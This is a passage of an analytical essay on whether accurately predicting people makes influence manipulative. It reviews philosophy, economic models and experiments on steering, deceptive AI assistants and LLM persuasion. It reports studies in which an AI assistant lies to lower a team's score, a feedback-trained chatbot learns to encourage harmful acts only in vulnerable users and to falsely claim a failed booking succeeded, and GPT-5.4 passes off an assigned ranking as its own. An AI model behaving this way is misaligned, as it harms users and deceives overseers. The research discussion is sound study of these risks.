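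Bergmann's defence of God is less convincing than his comparison. Good motives do not rule out manipulation. In Cohen's example, Michael manipulates Rachel by hiding his own plans so that she will take his excellent advice. If God got Stefana to marry John by letting her overhear a false rumour about a rival, he would seem to have manipulated her, however happy the marriage. If God would never go too far, he can be trusted with control, but that does not tell us which uses of control would go too far. Even if a creator has special rights over his creatures, an employer or a language company has no such rights over Dana.

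Perfect foresight can still make an influencer more responsible for what happens. In his *Historical and Critical Dictionary*, first published in 1697, Pierre Bayle described a comparison between Molina's God and a mother who knows for certain that her daughter will give up her virginity if a particular man asks her at a particular time and place. The mother arranges the meeting, takes her daughter there and leaves her to do as she likes. A mother who did the same with no idea what would happen would be far less to blame. This supports the claim that prediction is an aggravating factor, but only because people who foresee a bad result are more responsible for it. That is equally true of people who don't manipulate anyone, such as an engineer who knows that a bridge will fall.

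### Black and Diana

Two thought experiments about free will help separate prediction from influence. In one, which Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise. Although Black predicted Jones's decision perfectly and could have ensured the result, he did not manipulate Jones, because he did not influence him.

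Alfred Mele's example involves much more interference. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, and works out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man who brings it about. The man, Ernie, grows up, thinks the matter over and does what she planned. Many people feel that Ernie is not free. Philosophers use the case to argue that nobody in a deterministic universe would be free, because Ernie's actions have the same kind of causes as everyone else's.

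Suppose a second goddess predicts Ernie's whole future as well as Diana does but has no part in creating him. Nobody would say that she has done anything to him. So if Diana wronged Ernie, she must have done it by designing him. Even that probably isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense, because Ernie had no beliefs, wishes or weaknesses for Diana to work on when she acted.

### A judge who reasons perfectly

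In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set aside the puzzles about free will and asked how far an influencer can sway someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the influencer is doing. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge who wants to reach the right verdict convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. With no further evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

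The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. He can choose which test to run, where a "test" is any kind of investigation, such as forensic analysis. He doesn't know who is guilty when he chooses, he has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how reliable the test is.

A perfectly accurate test would get the prosecutor convictions in only 30% of cases. He does better with a test that, out of 100 defendants, is positive for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A positive result then means a 50% probability of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor gets convictions in 60% of cases, although everyone knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. If the test were positive for any more of the innocent, the probability of guilt after a positive result would fall below 50% and the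 judge would convict nobody.

The judge is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. That is 70% of the total, the same as when she had no evidence. With this test, she convicts twice as many people as she would with a perfect one.

The prosecutor knows exactly how the judge will respond to each result, and he chose the test on that basis. Most definitions of manipulation imply that he has not manipulated her, because he has not bypassed her reasoning or made it worse. Her beliefs are exactly what the evidence supports. His strategy also doesn't depend on secrecy. If he told her that he had picked the test to get as many convictions as possible, she would still convict after a positive result, because he chose it without knowing who was guilty, so his choice is not evidence of guilt or innocence. Klenk's indifference view, however, implies that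 he acted manipulatively, because he chose the test to get convictions and would have used a less informative one if it had produced more of them.

Many people will feel that something is badly wrong here, but that may be because half of the people the judge convicts are innocent. Those defendants have a much stronger complaint than she does, and the prosecutor was not trying to influence them. The judge might also object that a prosecutor ought to help the court find the truth and that he could have ordered a better test. That objection is fair, but she could make the same one to a prosecutor who ordered a poor test out of laziness, without considering how she would respond.

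### A prosecutor who knows the judge

Judges differ, and a prosecutor might know more or less about which one he faces. The following extension is not from Kamenica and Gentzkow's article. Suppose half of all judges are lenient and convict at a 50% probability of guilt, and the other half are strict and convict only at 75%. A positive result persuades a strict judge only if the test is positive for at most one in seven innocent defendants. At that rate, out of 100 defendants, the test is positive for the 30 who are guilty and for 10 of the 70 who are innocent, so a positive result means a 75% probability of guilt.

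A prosecutor who can't tell which kind of judge he has must use the same test for both. He does best with the test that suits strict judges, which also persuades lenient ones and gets convictions in 40% of cases. The test that suits lenient judges gets convictions in 60% of cases before lenient judges but none before strict ones, an average of 30%. A prosecutor who can tell the judges apart gives each the test that suits her and averages 50%.

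| Test used | Lenient judge convicts | Strict judge convicts | Average | Lenient judge is right | Strict judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge's test for both | 40% | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Lenient judge's test for both | 60% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| A different test for each | 60% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Once the prosecutor can recognise a lenient judge, the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, which she could have achieved without any test. When he was unsure which kind of judge he faced, he had to give her better evidence than she required, in case she was strict. The strict judge's accuracy stays at 90%, but by her own standards she gains nothing from the test either. Her 75% threshold means she considers convicting an innocent person three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Out of 100 defendants, the test leads her to convict 10 innocent people, which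 she considers as bad as acquitting all 30 guilty ones, as she would have done without it.

Better prediction has therefore made the lenient judge worse off, though she still reasons perfectly and nobody has deceived her. Similarly, a seller might discover the most a buyer would pay and charge exactly that. The buyer may have good reason to resent this, but the seller doesn't have to trick or pressure him. People can reasonably object to being predicted even when nobody manipulates them, because their unpredictability protected them.

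Being able to predict the judge would not force the prosecutor to exploit her. If he wanted her to reach the right verdict, he could order a test that always identified the guilty, and he could predict just as accurately that she would convict only them. The conviction rate would fall to 30%, and all her verdicts would be right.

### Users who do not ask why they were shown something

The judge knows how the prosecutor's test works and allows for it, an advantage most people lack. If he secretly ran ten tests and reported only the most damaging result, a judge who thought he had run just one would overestimate the probability of guilt. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues study a target with this kind of weakness in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025).

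In their model, a platform offers a user one of several products at a time, and the user learns only slowly how good each product is. Some products also have "glossiness", their term for attributes that make a product look better than it is. A glossy product may look attractive, for example, or appeal to a bias that makes people overrate it for a while. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a shorter account, explains that the platform uses data on similar users to find out which products tend to be glossy and to estimate quality more accurately.

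In the *Online Appendix for “When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation”*, the user revises her opinion of a product by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, according to whether she has had bad news about it. Her opinion changes only if the platform has offered the product and she has bought it, so she draws no conclusion from the platform's choice to show her one product rather than another.

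Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's better data benefit users if a product's gloss wears off quickly and make them worse off if it lasts. When users soon see through a glossy product, the platform can't profit from it for long, so it does better to use its data to find them good products. When the gloss lasts, the platform can keep selling them poor ones. Ali Makhdoumi, one of the economists, gave impulse buying as an example in *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. He said platforms can predict the forces behind it and "may use them for gain".

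A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the same data can have opposite effects. Suppose a website recommends one of two language courses, one sound and one glossy, to Dana for the coming year. The sound course is worth £2 a month more to her than it costs. The glossy one is worth £6 a month less than it costs, but she doesn't notice until its appeal fades, and then she cancels and stops using the site. The site earns £3 a month from the sound course and £5 from the glossy one, because the glossy one's looks tempt her to buy extras. Without data on similar users, the site can't tell which course is which and picks one at random.

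If the gloss lasts two months, the site would earn £10 from the glossy course and £36 from the sound one, so a site with good data recommends the sound course and Dana gains £24 over the year. Random picking would have gained her £6 on average. If the gloss lasts ten months, the site would earn £50 from the glossy course, so it recommends that one and Dana loses £60. Random picking would have cost her £18 on average. The site's data and its forecast of her reaction are equally good in both cases.

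Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a platform with more products can manipulate users more, by showing them more low-quality, glossy ones. In the example, suppose Dana takes the site's next recommendation when a course disappoints her, instead of leaving. Six glossy courses that each fooled her for two months would earn the site £60, so gloss would be profitable even if it wore off quickly.

Most definitions of manipulation imply that the site manipulates Dana when it recommends the glossy course. It gets her to buy by encouraging a mistake about quality, and it relies on her not realising why she is seeing the course. It would gain much less from its data if she knew that it favoured courses that look better than they are, because she could then discount her first impressions. The prosecutor's forecasts are as good as the site's, but he would lose nothing by telling the judge how he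 chose the test.

### What perfect accuracy leaves open

In all three settings, an influencer can act on a perfect prediction without manipulating anyone, so perfect accuracy is not sufficient for manipulation. The disciples can tell the donkey's owner why they want it, the prosecutor can order a test that identifies the guilty, and the site can recommend the sound course because it is better for Dana. The religious example is the weakest, because Adams may be right that nobody could have such knowledge of free choices and use it as Molina supposed, but the other two do not depend on any view about free will.

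A defender of the sufficiency claim might fall back on a weaker one, that an influencer who could predict perfectly would nearly always manipulate people in practice. The models can't test this, because they fix the influencer's options in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't lie, and the platform can only choose which product to show. But an adviser who writes to Dana can write any number of new messages, and we can't work out from a model how often the most effective one would be honest.

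How the target thinks is also an assumption in these models. No real judge calculates probabilities exactly, and a taste for glossy products is only one of many human weaknesses. Economists can prove that a platform would exploit a given bias under certain conditions, but only experiments can measure how far real people's biases can be used to steer them.

Idealised cases also tend to leave out how people react when they learn what someone has predicted about them. Rachel, who compulsively does the opposite of what Michael does, might treat his forecasts the same way. Whether he told her he expected her to take the master's degree or to refuse it, she would do the opposite. Even if Michael knew this, he could not be open with her about his prediction and still be right. A thought experiment can't show how many people are like Rachel.

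## Experiments in which a model of people is used to steer them

Researchers have mostly used simple computer tasks with small payments to test how far a response model can steer real people. The models differ in what information they use about the target. A population-level model makes the same prediction for everyone in the same situation, for example that people get careless towards the end of a long task. An individual model also uses what one person has done before, and might predict that she will now switch options because she usually does after a disappointment. Some systems combine the two, learning from a crowd how people tend to react and then applying this to one person's history.

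### Training a program to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system for a task in which participants chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiley or sad face showed whether they had won a cent. Before each choice, the system set which squares, if any, would pay. It was designed to get people to choose one particular square as often as possible. But it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target square.

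Training such a program directly on people would have taken far too many of them. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained it on a simulation first:

1. They trained a recurrent neural network on the choices of 484 people who had done the task with no such program steering them. The network kept a running summary of each person's choices and rewards, and used it to predict the next choice.
2. They then stopped training that network and let it stand in for a human player. A second network, the adversary, decided the rewards in a large number of simulated sessions. It scored a point each time the simulated player chose the favoured square, and so learned which rewards to assign when.
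3. Finally, they used both networks on new participants. The first network followed each person's choices and updated its summary of her, and the adversary used this summary to decide her next rewards.

The 157 new participants chose the favoured square 70% of the time on average. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of rewards, not with a control group. The adversary scored 76.4% against the simulated player, so the model was somewhat easier to steer than real people.

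The adversary worked mainly by placing the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person rarely found them. Some simulated players tended to return to the favoured square straight after trying the other one without success, and the adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left.

A participant who concluded that the favoured square paid better was reasoning sensibly from what she had seen, but the program had arranged for her to see a misleading sample. Most definitions would count this as manipulation. The influence was hidden, as Susser and colleagues require, and it worked by producing a false belief, as Noggle's accounts require. Klenk would agree, because the program assigned rewards only for their effect on her choices. The manipulation did her very little harm, since each choice had only a cent at stake.

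In a second task, participants saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one. The adversary decided when the rare shapes appeared but couldn't change how many there were. It received no information about the participant's performance, so it had only a population-level model. It put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people in the training data had made more errors. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the shapes in random order. It is doubtful that this is manipulation, because pressing a key too quickly is neither a faulty belief nor a failure to act on one's better judgement. An exam that puts its hardest questions last may have a similar effect.

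In a third task, participants received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with a partner, played by a program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues first modelled the behaviour of 232 people whose partner repaid at random. They then used this model to train one adversary to earn as much as possible for itself and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal.

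The selfish adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. It earned more from its 209 investors than the random partner or the fair adversary did. The fair adversary, with 155 investors, left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than the other two did. It also began with generous repayments to build trust, but its investors were right to trust it. When someone invested 10 units, it typically repaid about 10 of the resulting 30, which left both sides with 20. The selfish adversary exploited people's trust, which is manipulation by almost any definition. The fair adversary relied on the same forecasts, but calling it manipulative requires a view like Klenk's.

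### Detecting a steering program from its effects

When a program arranges someone's rewards, she sees only her own wins and losses and can hardly tell what the program is doing. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way for an auditor to work this out from records of her behaviour. They fitted a recurrent network with only four internal units to people's choices in a two-option reward task and a key-pressing task. They then calculated where the network's preference would settle if the same event kept happening.

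In the reward task with ordinary rewards, the network chose one side about 56% of the time after repeated failures to win on one option. When an adversary controlled the rewards, it chose the other side about 75% of the time after the same failures. George and colleagues report that reactions to winning did not change significantly.

An auditor could fit such a network to each user's records and flag those whose preferences had drifted outside the normal range. Drift alone would not prove manipulation, since preferences would also drift if one option improved. George and colleagues also found that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how far an adversary could move them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been nearly indifferent between the options to begin with. Such a forecast could help a company find susceptible users as well as help a regulator protect them.

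### Models against psychological hunches

If better prediction makes manipulation more effective, the best model of people should also be the best tool for steering them. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition that came close to testing this. It used the two-option task that Dezfouli and colleagues later adapted, with 100 choices and 25 rewards for each option. Entrants could design their reward schedules with a quantitative model of choice or with psychological rules of thumb. In one track, the schedule was fixed in advance and the same for everyone, so any model behind it had to describe people in general. In the other, the schedule could respond to each person's choices.

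Dan and Loewenstein first simulated a participant who followed Q-learning, a simple model in which people estimate each option's average payoff from experience. A fixed reward schedule designed for that model got this participant to choose the favoured option 64% of the time. A rule of thumb that put the favoured option's rewards first and the other's last achieved 55%. A schedule designed for a different model, CATIE, achieved only 53%, so a schedule based on a detailed model can do worse than a rule of thumb if the model doesn't match the participant.

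The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that using a quantitative model was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or intuition. It used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices.

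Two competitors, however, did well by relying on psychological hunches. Their best fixed schedule got people to choose the favoured option about 64% of the time. *Behind RaCaS*, their account of the contest, reports that this was not significantly different from the winning result in the fixed-schedule track. In the other track, their program got people to choose the favoured option 69.8% of the time, more than any other entry in either track.

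The program rewarded every second choice of the favoured option, then every third, then every fourth and so on, as long as the person stuck with that option (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). If they tried the other option, the pattern paused until they came back. The program mostly put the other option's rewards where someone following the pattern would miss them, or left them until the end. Following the pattern cost people money. People who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while the rest won 24.6.

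The competition does not show that a model that predicts people better also steers them better. CATIE steered people better than Q-learning did, but Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein present steering as an alternative to the usual statistical ways of comparing models, and a model could do well on the statistical tests and still steer badly, or the reverse. The winning entry had no fitted model, only a good hunch about people in general and a record of what each person had just done. The neural networks of Dezfouli and colleagues, trained on hundreds of people, achieved about the same 70% in nearly the same task, though with different participants. Reacting to each person probably helped the winning entry, but we can't tell how much, because the entry also relied on a different psychological idea from the fixed schedules.

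*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two response models more directly. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted, and the team scored the points given to correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. It then secretly tried to lower the team's score, sometimes giving correct answers to keep the students' trust. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the student who had been right most often so far.

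The assistant planned its lies to 12 of the teams using a psychological model in which trust depends on how often someone has been right or wrong. It planned its lies to the other 13 using a neural network, which predicted more accurately how students would divide their points. Both models applied general assumptions about trust to the team's own record of right and wrong answers. The lies planned with the network lowered scores significantly, and significantly more than those planned with the psychological model. The effect of the lies planned with the psychological model could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

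This is some evidence that better prediction makes deception more effective, but it isn't conclusive because the two versions of the assistant also used different formulas for success and planned different numbers of rounds ahead. The 2026 version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological model "does not lag too far behind".

These tasks give the influencer advantages that are rare in ordinary life. The program controls every reward or sees every answer, it learns at once what people did, and the participants have no earlier attachment to either square. Musaffar and colleagues point out that their method depends on prompt and accurate information about who was right, which most real decisions don't provide. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measured a large effect, 1.16 standard deviations, but they also cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges was only 0.04 standard deviations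 after correction for publication bias. Getting people to click on a square for a cent is therefore weak evidence that an adviser with a similar model could keep Dana on her language course.

### Altering the explanations people see

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) used tasks closer to real decisions. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. For each case, they saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case had contributed to the recommendation.

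Li and Yin first collected the decisions of between 42 and 80 people for each task. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then chose the decision they wanted for each new case and gradually adjusted the explanation's scores until the network predicted that people would make that decision. The altered explanation still had to support the AI's recommendation, but no longer had to reflect how the AI had reached it. The network did not distinguish between individuals, so everyone judging the same case in the same condition saw the same altered explanation.

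In one experiment, Li and Yin used this method to make people's decisions less fair. They tried, for example, to get participants to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In three of the four tasks, people who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions, on at least one of two measures, than people who saw explanations from two standard methods.

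In another experiment, Li and Yin used the same behaviour models to help people rely on the AI when it was likely to be right and overrule it when it was likely to be wrong. They estimated the best decision by combining the AI's recommendation with human judgement, then altered the AI's explanations to lead people to that decision. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic text, where participants were right more than 80% of the time without this help.

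In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The ratings don't show whether people would notice the alterations if warned to look for them.

The helpful version is a hard case for definitions of manipulation. Hanna might excuse it if it improved people's deliberation overall. But participants believed the scores explained the AI's reasoning, when Li and Yin had chosen them for their effect. By the standard of Susser and colleagues, this is manipulation for a good end, like that of the friends who secretly plant articles about calories. An honest designer with the same knowledge could have told participants that the AI was often wrong about cases like the one in front of them.

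In the task about biased text, the network mispredicted 35% of decisions and had no information about individuals, yet the altered explanations made people's judgements significantly less fair. A rough model of how people in general would respond was enough to manipulate them.

### Learning to single out a minority

Some researchers expect models of individuals to be far more dangerous. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system trained to know a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could work out which arguments and appeals would influence that user most. The paper argues for this claim but does not test it.

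*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a language model learned to treat vulnerable users differently, even though nobody had built a separate response model or told it to look for them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users. Other language models supplied the users' approval or disapproval. The researchers then trained the model to give more of the kinds of reply that had won approval, and repeated the process several times.

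In one setting, the simulated users treated the model as a therapist and wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all of them approved of encouragement, the model soon learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest approved of sound advice. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and to behave appropriately with the others. It told them apart by cues in their background descriptions, such as a hint that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that anyone was gullible.

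This is targeting of a type of user rather than an individual. Williams and colleagues note that training a separate model for each user would allow finer adjustments, and they expect this to make the problem worse.

The model encouraged vulnerable users because such replies had won approval in training, though nobody intended it to manipulate anyone. This fits the condition from Pepp and colleagues that an influence must occur partly because it tends to have its effect. Yudkowsky's entry on user maximization had described the same incentive years earlier. The model behaved well with the other 98% for the same reason, since sound advice won their approval. It resembled Dana's first adviser, who sends her an honest message only when that works best.

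Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable and an auditor reads the conversations of 50 users chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none of those users is gameable. Williams and colleagues also gave the model standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and it scored about the same as before the training.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe conversation helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the data often worked better, but it could backfire. In a separate setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and it learned to win approval by claiming that the booking had succeeded. When the data was filtered, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users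 out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

Because the users were simulated, these experiments can't show how often real people would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly would, and that a small minority is enough. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and that OpenAI's disclosures in 2025 drew attention to sycophancy as a risk of doing so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with real participants in the United States, Britain and India, but these measured how a model influenced people in conversation, not what it would learn from their approval.

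## Experiments on personalised persuasion by AI

The chatbot that learned to single out vulnerable users interacted only with simulated people. Other researchers have had AI systems try to persuade real people, giving only some of the systems personal details about the person. If AI systems are persuasive because they know the individual, the systems with those details should change many more minds.

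### Personal details and political opinions

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Each of the 8,587 American participants read one message, except for a control group that read nothing. GPT-4 tailored some messages to between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation and party. It tailored others to incorrect facts about the reader and wrote the rest for a general audience.

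Compared with the control group, the fitted messages raised support by an average of 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the fitted messages did clearly worse, raising support by 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the general ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on crude ideas of how groups such as Democrats think. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they agreed that their result does not rule out a benefit from personalisation, since they had tested only one model with one style of prompt.

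A conversation gives a system more chances to use information about a person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 short debates with 900 people in the United States for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, arguing a randomly assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent had access to the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

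Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had those facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than participants who debated a person who didn't have them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). That figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. When neither had the facts, the odds of greater agreement were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a person, a difference that could be due to chance. The two estimates imply that having the facts raised the odds for GPT-4 by about half. That comparison between GPT-4 with and without the facts used 150 debates of each kind and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The same facts did not detectably help human debaters.

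GPT-4 wrote in much the same style whether or not it had personal facts about its opponent. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which points it raised.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in two of the three methods of personalisation they also received nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. This information added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Several other changes mattered more:

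| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect (two open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

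The study had enough participants to rule out a large average benefit from these methods with the models it tested. Those models are now old, and newer ones may make better use of personal information.

### Predicting replies without a profile

Choosing replies by their predicted effect requires a response model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given everything said so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move the person most. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, but only 0.63 on average to that of commercial ones, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

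The forecasts improved persuasion even without a profile. A response model can therefore be useful when it is based only on what people in general respond to and what this person has said in the last few minutes. So the small benefit from demographic facts doesn't prove that prediction hardly matters.

This system works like Dana's first adviser, who sends whatever message is most likely to keep her on her language course. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it to forecast changes of opinion, not to check whether a reply was true, and the share of accurate claims in the open models' conversations fell by 2.22 percentage points. But the false claims may not have been what made the replies persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with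 factual claims, and the inaccuracy may have been a by-product of producing so many.

That gives the aggravating claim some support, because an influencer that selects messages only for their effect can become less truthful even if false claims don't make its messages more effective. The drop in accuracy was small, though, and a designer could reduce it by discarding inaccurate replies before choosing among the rest, as Dana's second adviser does.

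### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait. They asked 120 people which advertisement in each pair was more effective. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted favoured the extraverts' advertisement by a further 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.63). Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had no detectable effect.

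*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar result for real political advertisements from Facebook. First 440 people and then another 804 rated the advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their own level of openness. But such ratings are much weaker evidence of influence than buying a phone or changing one's vote would be. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's personality and emotional language changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave.

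Another difference is how well the system used its information. In principle, more information can't make a persuader worse, because the persuader can ignore it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, rather than whether it can work. But real systems often fail to ignore information that doesn't help. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than general ones in one study but not in another. Appeals fitted to the wrong sort of person did worst in both, which may be because people find a message plainly meant for somebody else less relevant than a general one.

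It also matters whether people can talk back, because an AI system in conversation soon learns what they think, even if the experimenters have told it nothing. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged seven turns, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile added to what people revealed themselves. This can't fully explain the small effect, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from personal facts even in a single message, when the reader had said nothing. Not every study has found conversation more persuasive, either. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found neither customised nor interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

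Perhaps the facts in these studies had too little to do with the question. A person's age and education have little relevance to whether the country should impose sanctions on China, though they are more relevant to how she should invest her savings.

### Advice fitted to a person's life

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment on investment advice with 240 Americans who had owned shares. Each participant ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The researchers had picked companies that people could reasonably put in any order. They assigned GPT-5.4 one of the six possible rankings in rotation and told it to defend that ranking as its own judgement.

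The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation independently. With style-based personalisation, GPT-5.4 matched its tone, reply length and degree of hedging to the participant's personality. With context-based personalisation, it tied every argument to the participant's life and values, for example by connecting a company's steady growth to the participant's job or age. All versions had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, and used the same evidence in the same order.

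Among people who received context-based personalisation, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.62 to 4.68). They also moved further towards GPT-5.4's ranking, by an average of 1.48 compared with 0.98 for the others, where 4 is the greatest possible distance. Matching people's style had no reliable effect once the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

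Even this result depends on which outcome is measured. Personal context changed how participants ranked the companies, but it did not detectably change how likely they said they were to invest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the likelihood of investing in GPT-5.4's favourite rose by an average of 17.5 points with personal context and 16.0 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 was arguably manipulative, even though it used accurate company data and often reminded people that the decision was theirs. An honest adviser would have used facts about the participant to decide what to recommend, but GPT-5.4 had its ranking before it knew anything about the participant. When it told someone that a company suited her stage of life, it implied that her stage of life had influenced the recommendation. If the rotation had given it the opposite ranking, it would have used the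 same facts about her to support that ranking.

By the standard of Susser and colleagues, this was manipulation, because participants didn't know the most important fact about why they were getting the advice. On Klenk's indifference view, at least the choice of personal details was manipulative too. Every condition involved the pretence, and 26.7% of participants changed their ranking even when GPT-5.4 used neither kind of personalisation. Knowing about people's lives made an existing deception more effective, as the aggravating claim predicts.

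### Evidence fitted to a person's beliefs

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 talk with people about a conspiracy theory each person believed, using evidence fitted to that individual. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, the conversations reduced belief by about 21%, and the effect was still there two months later.

It makes sense here to fit the evidence to a person's reasons. A man who thinks the Moon landings were faked because the flag seems to flutter needs to hear how the flag was made, not why the shadows in the photographs look as they do. Message B similarly answers Dana's real objection to the drills. If GPT-4 gives the man accurate evidence that he can check, few definitions would count this as manipulation, even though GPT-4 chose the evidence because of what he believes. Influence fitted to an individual can improve that person's reasoning,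 which counts against the claim that accurate prediction is enough to make influence manipulative.

We can't tell from the 21% figure how much of the effect came from tailoring the evidence to each person, because good evidence might have worked on these people even in a standard form. Hackenburg and colleagues' results on politics suggest that the evidence matters a great deal. Across their eight prompting strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But Rahman and colleagues kept the evidence constant and found that connecting it to people's lives changed their rankings. A direct test for conspiracy beliefs would compare a tailored conversation with an equally detailed rebuttal written for everyone who holds the same theory.

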